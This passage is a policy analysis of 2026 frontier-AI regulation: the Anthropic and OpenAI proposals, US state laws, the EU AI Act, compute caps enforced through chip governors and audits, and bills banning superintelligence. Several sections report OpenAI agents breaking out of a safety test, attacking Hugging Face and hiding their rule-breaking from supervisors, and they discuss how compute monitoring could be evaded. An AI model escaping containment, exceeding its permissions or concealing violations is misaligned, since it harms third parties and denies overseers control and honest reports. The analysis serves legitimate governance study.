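OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, also calls for compulsory testing but leaves the release decision to the developer. Once it had the staff and expertise, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but OpenAI specifies that its role is "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

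OpenAI also writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. That principle is hard to reconcile with letting each lab overrule the government's evaluator about its own model.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's text, argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is in practice a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement," not really a gate. A company that ignored a warning would risk bad publicity before the release and lawsuits after it. Khan thinks this is workable for most of what OpenAI proposes, but not for catastrophes, since a lawsuit can't undo one. The deadline makes matters worse because a model would be released automatically if the evaluator was late, so companies would escape testing just when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests giving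 a late evaluator a limited extension instead.

Khan does credit OpenAI's design with preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's access to its customers. Someone who fears political abuse more than a dangerous release might prefer it for that reason, and the unpublished June order gives that fear some support. Anthropic would address the same fear by letting a court check the regulator.

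The proposals differ most on what happens when a test goes badly or runs late. If testers found that a model would guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen despite its safeguards, the agency in Anthropic's proposal could seek to block the company's releases, while CAISI could only advise against release under OpenAI's proposal. If the testers ran out of time, OpenAI's proposal would let the company release the model, but Anthropic's would treat giving testers too little time as a violation.

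Both companies also face suspicion that they want rules only large firms can afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most small firms, which partly answers this criticism. But Khan compares OpenAI's requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier, and the comparison could also apply to Anthropic's.

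### What the law already requires

The state laws that Anthropic supported are much weaker than either company's proposal. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Brookings describes this as a choice of disclosure over "control or capability restrictions." New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

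According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE required outside evaluation, and California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final laws include neither requirement. Illinois kept its requirement. The laws' compute thresholds are also high. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. These counts are estimates because companies rarely publish the figures. If they are roughly right, the California and New York laws exclude most of the models that Anthropic's compute threshold would cover.

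The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and officials can add smaller models that pose such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission does not approve models before launch, but it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and can fine a developer that refuses.

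| Law or proposal | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalties | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Tests for four risks, public reports, outside evaluation, security, incident reports within 15 days | Civil penalties that grow with global revenue and repeat violations | Yes, if lawmakers adopt that option |
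| OpenAI's blueprint (proposed) | The most capable models; no threshold given | CAISI evaluation before release, published findings, annual audit, incident reports | "Enforceable consequences," with no amounts, and liability for severe harm | No |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety framework, reports on new models, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
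| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Public safety framework, incident reports on California's timetable, annual outside audits from 2028 | Civil penalties | No |
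| EU AI Act (in force) | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or others that officials designate | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not by prior approval, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |

ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair criticism of the state laws, under which a company could comply by publishing a poor plan and following it. It is too sweeping for the EU Act, which obliges developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The EU still relies heavily on companies' own assessments. The code of practice that most large developers use to comply calls for outside evaluators, but CSIS notes that it makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already considered safe or when the developer can't find suitable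 experts.

Congress has moved towards a power to block releases but has not passed one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September 2026, none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block certain unsafe models and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

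By early December, three more detailed bills proposed giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the means to test advanced models and block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing scheme, requiring companies to get approval before each release, much as Altman had proposed in 2023. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would set such standards and place government evaluators inside the companies.

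### Danger before release

A test just before release comes too late for some dangers. Companies can use a model internally for months before they release it. During that time, somebody could steal the model, it could attack other computers, or staff could use it to build a more dangerous successor. In 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, which a rule about public releases would not cover.

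OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge the problem. OpenAI writes that evaluations at release "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility," and it would add periodic outside assessments of powerful models used internally and of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would require the six-monthly risk report to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than those on sale. It would also require developers to protect their models against thieves and disloyal employees. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. A bill from the Office of Representative Whitesides would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own.

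A regulator would learn more from these measures about what happens inside a company, but most of them would not let it intervene. Six months is a long time between reports if AI is speeding up its own development, and Anthropic concedes that reports may have to become more frequent. Its proposed remedies apply to "deployment," a word it also uses for internal use. A court might therefore let the agency restrict a model inside the company, but nothing in the framework would stop a training run.

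The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. That is close to the earliest point at which there is a finished model to test. Stopping a model any earlier would mean predicting its abilities, a difficulty the tiered standards also face before training. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. Until then, the Commerce Secretary would have to rely on emergency orders to halt a model, and would have to learn of the danger without these tests.

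### Who would run the tests, and which tests

Regulators also lack staff and agreed tests. Khan points out that nobody has settled how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that even tests for cyber and biological capability lack common methods. Agreeing on definitions could also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

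A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects expert staff to be a bigger constraint than computing power, because testing a model costs far less than training it, while AI companies pay specialists much more than the government does. Most people with the right experience have worked at those companies, so CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest. Hardly any private auditors can yet audit a frontier developer, so they are not a quick substitute. Anthropic admits that a mature body of independent evaluators does not exist, yet it would give developers only six months to hire an evaluator.

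Khan proposes that the government do the testing itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on the companies for their fees, and they could work more easily with classified information about weapons. ARI agrees that the government should start the work and hand it over only if a sound private market develops. CAISI already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Because these agreements are voluntary, they show that companies will cooperate with a tester but don't establish whether they would accept a decision to block a release.

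Funding and hiring rules could ease the staff shortage fairly quickly, but they can't alone produce a valid test for loss of control. Companies hold much of the knowledge needed for one, and Khan warns that if industry writes the benchmarks, even a neutral law would in effect let industry regulate itself. Khan would let companies contribute, but have a public body publish the methods, get independent experts to check them and make the final decision.

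Until such tests exist, much depends on what the law requires a regulator to do when a result is inconclusive. If the agency must find that a model is dangerous before it can act, the company can sell the model. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, Congress could instead require the regulator to refuse approval until the company had better evidence. For the most capable systems, that would bring licensing close to the Future of Life Institute's position, even if the law never mentioned AGI.

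## Limits on computing power

Under a compute cap, regulators would not have to test a model for loss of control, and they could check compliance because compute depends on physical machines. Anyone can copy software across a border at almost no cost, but the most capable AI needs thousands of specialised chips that few firms can make. Aguirre describes the supply chain in *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of his essay Keep the Future Human that proposes the cap. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Only a few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the chips and build hardware from them. A government could therefore check most large-scale computing with the help of a handful of companies.

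Ordinary computers are far too slow to reach the training limit Aguirre now proposes. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) puts the speed of a top gaming card at 330 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one card would need about 96,000 years to reach the limit.

### Counting the operations

Aguirre's scheme starts with a standard method of counting computation. NIST would write the method for the United States, and international standards bodies would then adopt it. The count includes every computation that could have changed the model's output, from preparing the data to the last stage of training.

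Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* extends this to models built from other models. For a fine-tuned model, which a developer has trained further for some purpose, the total includes the compute used for the original model and for the extra training. For a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's answers, the total includes the larger model's training compute as well as its own. Suppose a lab trains a large model with 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, then uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to distill it into a small one. The small model counts as at least 8.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Without this rule, a company could build a huge model in-house and sell a small copy that seemed to have used almost no compute.

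The rules for counting compute have gaps. If a company trains several models and its staff discard most of them, the compute used to train the discarded ones doesn't count. The company could use ten times the compute cap on experiments in search of a better algorithm, as long as the model it kept stayed under the cap. The count also stops wherever a person has made "a significant change" to the input, a phrase Aguirre doesn't define. Text from the web is another problem, because other AI models wrote some of it and nobody could trace how much compute those models used.

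A standard that limits computing power needs to specify the precision of the operations it counts. Otherwise, two labs could report the same total for very different training runs. Chips do arithmetic faster at lower precision, and Aguirre noted in 2023 that the difference can be tenfold. He suggested counting in 16-bit operations.

### Reporting and the two caps

Developers would report any model that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training or runs faster than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. At first they would send a regulator good-faith estimates every quarter. Later they would have to attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output.

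The legal limits are a hundred times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s when running. The Future of Life Institute uses the same numbers for its top risk tier. Aguirre chose 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP as a starting point, which was more than developers had used to train any model by early 2025, and expected governments to adjust it. In 2023 he had not proposed a specific limit, but suggested that about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-4, might separate AI that competes with people from AI that surpasses them.

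The limit on computing power for running a model is also generous. It is 10,000 to 100,000 times what a model needs to handle text as fast as a person, so one system could do the reading and writing of that many people at once. Reaching this limit would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Aguirre's rough conversion.

Dividing one limit by the other shows how they fit together:

10<sup>27</sup> FLOP ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days

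A cluster working at the running limit would therefore reach the training limit in just under four months. A real training run would take longer, because chips rarely work at their full rated speed. The running limit doesn't apply during training, however, so a company with a cluster ten times faster could reach the training limit in 12 days.

In Aguirre's chapter, the 10<sup>27</sup> limit covers all the compute behind an output, including the compute for running the model. An autonomous system that worked at the maximum legal speed and built on its own earlier results, without significant human input, would reach the limit within 116 days even if its training had used no compute. It would then have to stop until a person stepped in. The institute's table applies 10<sup>27</sup> only to training, so its limit would not require this pause.

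### Enforcement in the chips

Aguirre proposes that the US government first ask companies, on national security grounds, to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. The request would cover companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips. Within about a year, the government would require them to register all runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and require chipmakers to build controls into their products. A cluster capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to keep computing. An agency would compare the governor's totals with the register to find undeclared runs.

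The chips could support this in several ways:

- **Location.** The governor sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
- **Connections.** A chip links only to others on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metering.** A chip performs a licensed number of operations and then stops until it receives a new licence.
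- **Speed.** The hardware prevents a model from running faster than a set rate.
- **Proof of training.** The chips produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and compute behind a model.

Phones already have similar features, such as remote locking after a theft. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that AI chips had the hardware for a first version, though a robust system would need new generations of chips.

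A governor can abuse its power to withhold permission. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation," but he prefers that to a government merging with AI companies and taking over the AI. He would let the governor see only usage data, not models or training data. He also suggests a licence could need signatures from several governors, so that no single one could switch off a data centre.

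Actual work on chip controls in 2025 was much narrower, and focused on locating chips to catch smuggling abroad, not on limiting training at home. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea that July. Nvidia objected to anything stronger. In August, after Chinese officials questioned it about possible backdoors in one of its chips, the company said its products had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. By December it had built optional software that lets data centre operators check where their chips are.

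None of these measures counts operations or can stop a training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), one of the more detailed plans of late 2026, relies on company logs and outside auditors instead of special chips. A government that adopted Aguirre's caps now would probably also have to rely on companies' own figures at first.

### Would the cap stop anything?

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes the later stages of training. So if lawmakers had imposed the 10<sup>27</sup> cap in early 2025, most of these models would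 have used less than a tenth of the computing power it allowed.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models took more, perhaps 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Fable 5, and that a larger one planned for 2027 might take 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which would exceed the cap. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put leading models at around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Developers usually keep these numbers secret, so outsiders can't confirm the estimates. Aguirre's accounting might also give higher totals than Anthropic's, because if Anthropic distilled any of these models from a larger one, he would add the larger one's training.

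Kaplan puts the low figures down to fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast that progress is. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

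*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family shared a training recipe. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

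At that rate, a result that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today will need 10<sup>27</sup>/6<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when 6<sup>*t*</sup> = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. A capability that the cap blocks in January would then need only a tenth of the cap by the spring of the following year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used. When they included only the models with the best algorithms, the central estimate rose to ninefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. It treats distillation and other sources of progress separately.

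| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP becomes 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 1.3 times | 8.8 years |
| Image recognition, cited by Aguirre | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9 times | 1 year |
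| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50 times | 7 months |

The source of the gains matters for the cap. Distillation wouldn't help a company evade Aguirre's limit, because he counts the large model's training toward the small model's total. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so that kind of distillation doesn't explain their result.

Aguirre anticipated much of this. He writes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low, and he relies on licensing and liability for that purpose. The cap is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, so powerful models below it are compatible with his plan. The trend in efficiency is a more serious problem. He warned in a footnote that if the 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain in image recognition also held for the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for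 very long." The central estimate of the yearly gain for those systems is now more than twice as high.

### What it would cost to repair the cap

Aguirre's own answer is to **lower the cap over time**. To hold capability steady against a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a regulator would have to cut the limit from 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> after one year, 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two and 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. The last limit is less than a quarter of the compute GPT-4 is thought to have used. Since his limit applies to the compute behind every output, each cut would also make some existing models illegal to run, unless lawmakers exempted them. The regulator also wouldn't know how fast to lower the cap. Across the range that Ho and colleagues give, the correct cut after two years could be anywhere from zero to 2,500-fold.

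The burden will grow as hardware gets cheaper. Aguirre cites a study finding that the cost of a given level of computing performance falls by about 30% a year. He estimates that a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s cost about $5 million in early 2025. If the trend continues, the same cluster will cost around $840,000 in 2030, and many businesses and universities will own clusters that need a governor's permission.

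**Capping running compute** addresses a different weakness, that a model trained with little compute can do more if it has longer to work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. A limit on running speed would restrict large teams of agents even if they needed little compute to train, including useful teams, such as those working on medicine or mathematics. Enforcement is harder than for training, because 100,000 chips might be running one enormous system or many unrelated conversations. An inspector would need detailed logs or control over how the chips connect to tell which. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for each answer, this cap would loosen over time too.

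**Restricting research** targets the work that produces efficiency gains, including the discarded experiments that Aguirre's count leaves out. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they could improve AI capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and much of the rest goes to serving customers.

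Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could do the forbidden research on somebody else's computers or label it as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety work and serving customers, but they would still rather restrict some harmless research than let capabilities research through. Some safety and product work would be lost, and auditors would be able to see a company's most valuable secrets.

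Anthropic has begun to report part of this voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and the company says it will let outside evaluators monitor the figures. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a limit on them alone would leave a lot of hardware uncovered.

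**Using compute only as a first filter** is the easiest fix. Regulators would use the number of operations to choose which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what to do about them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish took a similar view after Kaplan's disclosure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He defended the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold that Anthropic has backed since June, though he expected it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

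A lower compute threshold covers more models, including harmless ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds instead, because they make models below any fixed threshold more capable, and a regulator can't do both with a single threshold.

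Sacks objects that a 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would burden small developers and favour rich ones. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exempt most small developers, but they could also let a small company with an unusually efficient algorithm escape the rules entirely.

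## A law banning superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would apply to a system based on what it can do, so a company could not avoid the ban by finding an algorithm that needs less compute. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill of this kind on September 23, 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other large models until a new federal department was ready to regulate them.

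### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue mainly from what AI companies admit. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders says that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The sponsors' main example is the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety test and attacked Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to their assigned task. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. Common Dreams lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers whose security lapses prompted the bill.

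Sanders fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, along with damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. He rejects half measures for a risk of that size, and compares the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. Casar adds that no other industry gets to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

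Some of the industry's staff agree. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* on the day the bill appeared that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot."

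The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain the agents they already have, which is a reason to stop and fix the problem. It is much weaker support for a permanent ban. To justify one, the sponsors must also show that nobody will ever control a superintelligence well enough, or that the public should never take the chance, and one failed exercise in 2026 can't settle either claim.

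### What the Act would forbid

The Act would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and then carry out the plan. Both definitions come from the bill text, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

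The first definition became narrower before the bill reached Congress. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, including any that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have banned AGI too. Under the later wording, a system that only matches human performance is not a superintelligence unless it meets the second definition.

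A regulator would struggle to apply the second definition directly, since it can't let a system try to overthrow a government and watch what happens. It would have to judge from lesser abilities. The Act names some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics," meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who analysed the text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, counts six on the list. They include the capacity to:

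- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

On Schlangen's reading, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits, and using it only inside a company would count as deploying it. The ban would cover far more than superintelligence. A model that was mediocre at most things but very good at designing pathogens would be illegal, and Schlangen argues that the list already covers models in use today.

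The sponsors' summaries sound milder. The section-by-section summary that Stan describes treats self-modification as a warning sign. The earlier summary has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and calls for destroying only superintelligence itself. A developer could comply with a duty to report and repair a list of faults, but if the same list defines a crime, the developer may already have broken the law by the time it discovers the fault. Casar himself spoke of a ban on systems with these traits, so the stricter reading is probably intended.

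### The pause and the new department

The pause would begin as soon as the Act became law. It would cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the threshold also used in Anthropic's framework and the EU AI Act. An early post about the bill, which Gary Marcus reproduced in his criticism of it, said all AI development in the United States would stop. Casar says it would not, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI.

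The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, rather than ending on a fixed date. The department would have cabinet rank and would monitor frontier systems at every stage, from development to use. A board of experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice.

Setting up a department can take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002, took over most of its agencies by the following March, but those agencies already had staff. A Department of AI would start with none and would have the same trouble hiring experts as CAISI. Congress would have to fund it, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. Few government departments ever meet the condition of being "fully staffed" if it is read strictly.

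This gives the President a lot of influence over how long the pause lasts. A President who wanted AI to advance quickly would have a strong incentive to fill the posts fast and approve lenient rules, while one who neglected the department would prolong the pause, perhaps for years. Opponents of AI could also prolong it by blocking nominees or funding in the Senate.

A pause would also become less effective the longer it lasted, because companies could keep training smaller models. Under Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, a developer would need only about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after two years to match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers could no longer test their ideas on the largest models. The ban would still apply to any small model that became a superintelligence, but nobody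 would have reviewed its development beforehand.

### One company's path through the law

Suppose a company called Alder is training a general-purpose model that will need 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and has used about a third of that when the Act takes effect. Alder must stop training that model. It can carry on with a much smaller model that reads medical scans, as long as that model has none of the forbidden traits.

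Eventually the department opens and publishes its rules. Alder then needs a charter, as would any company that builds or sells advanced AI. It also submits a plan for the large model before resuming development. The department has to rely largely on Alder's own forecast of what the finished model will be able to do.

Alder resumes training, and the department monitors the run. If tests find none of the forbidden traits, Alder applies for final approval and releases the model after receiving it. Roll Call describes this approval as a condition of public deployment, so Alder could apparently use a lawful model in-house while it waited.

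Now suppose that, late in training, tests show the model can design and run machine-learning experiments without help, which Alder didn't intend. The company reports the result, and the department supervises an attempt to remove the ability. That may be difficult, because a model that writes good software and reasons well about science has most of what it needs for AI research. If the attempt works, Alder can continue towards approval. If it fails, the law requires Alder to get rid of the model, and the company loses the money it spent on training.

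Alder's executives might instead say nothing and use the model to design its successor. Prosecutors could then charge them with possessing and deploying a forbidden system, even though no customer had used it. An individual would face up to 20 years in prison, and the company would face dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty." The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. US law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, though it punishes making an atomic weapon more harshly.

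The threat of prison for executives is one of the Act's stronger features. A rich company can easily pay a fine that would ruin a small one, but executives would have to serve their sentences themselves. The law would still depend on someone discovering the violation, probably a government monitor or an Alder employee in this example. Monitors who see only what the company shows them might miss it.

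### The British bill and the "skinny bill"

Britain had its own proposal by early September 2026, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both countries. The British bill came from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, and British bills rarely become law without government support.

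The bill's supporters appeal more to sovereignty than to the conduct of companies. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, one of them compared a superintelligence built in Britain to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres," under nobody's command and able to seize critical infrastructure. The comparison supports keeping such a system out of British data centres, but one running in Texas could also attack British infrastructure. The bill would directly affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Beyond that, its main value would be as an example to other countries, and ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

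Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, combined the domestic and international aims. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported in October that he wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, restrictions on developing superintelligence and an international agreement. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) said the debate would be in November. The US bill was therefore already before Congress when British MPs were only starting to debate the subject in the Commons.

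In the United States, Casar has suggested passing one part of the Act first. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The day before, the nonprofit evaluator METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would restrict recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation." He thought the bill might win some Republican votes.

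When the interviewer asked how this would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. It comes closest to a definition in the first trait on its list, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

A skinny bill could instead forbid an activity. For example, Congress could require that a person choose each large experiment and approve each change to how a company trains its models. A company could obey such a rule without predicting what a model might learn to do. But it could also easily satisfy the rule on paper by having one employee approve hundreds of an AI's suggestions a day without reading them. To prevent this, the bill would need a minimum standard of human review and inspectors to check it, so it might no longer be a skinny bill.

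Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a similar measure at the end of September. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes a comprehensive bill on the AI industry that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI. Khanna and Casar both present this restriction as temporary, which makes it easier to defend than the permanent ban in Casar's own Act. The temporary ban could still have much of the same effect, because it targets the process many people expect to lead to superintelligence.

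### Objections to the design

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, supports much of what the sponsors want. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about how to regulate AI and how to make it do what its developers intend. He also wants an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023. He opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He wrote this on September 3, before the sponsors released the full text, but the ban in the bill they introduced is still permanent and unilateral.

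The objection to permanence is good because the Act, unlike the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, sets no condition for lifting the ban. Even if a developer found a convincing proof in 2040 that a system was safe, building it would still be a crime.

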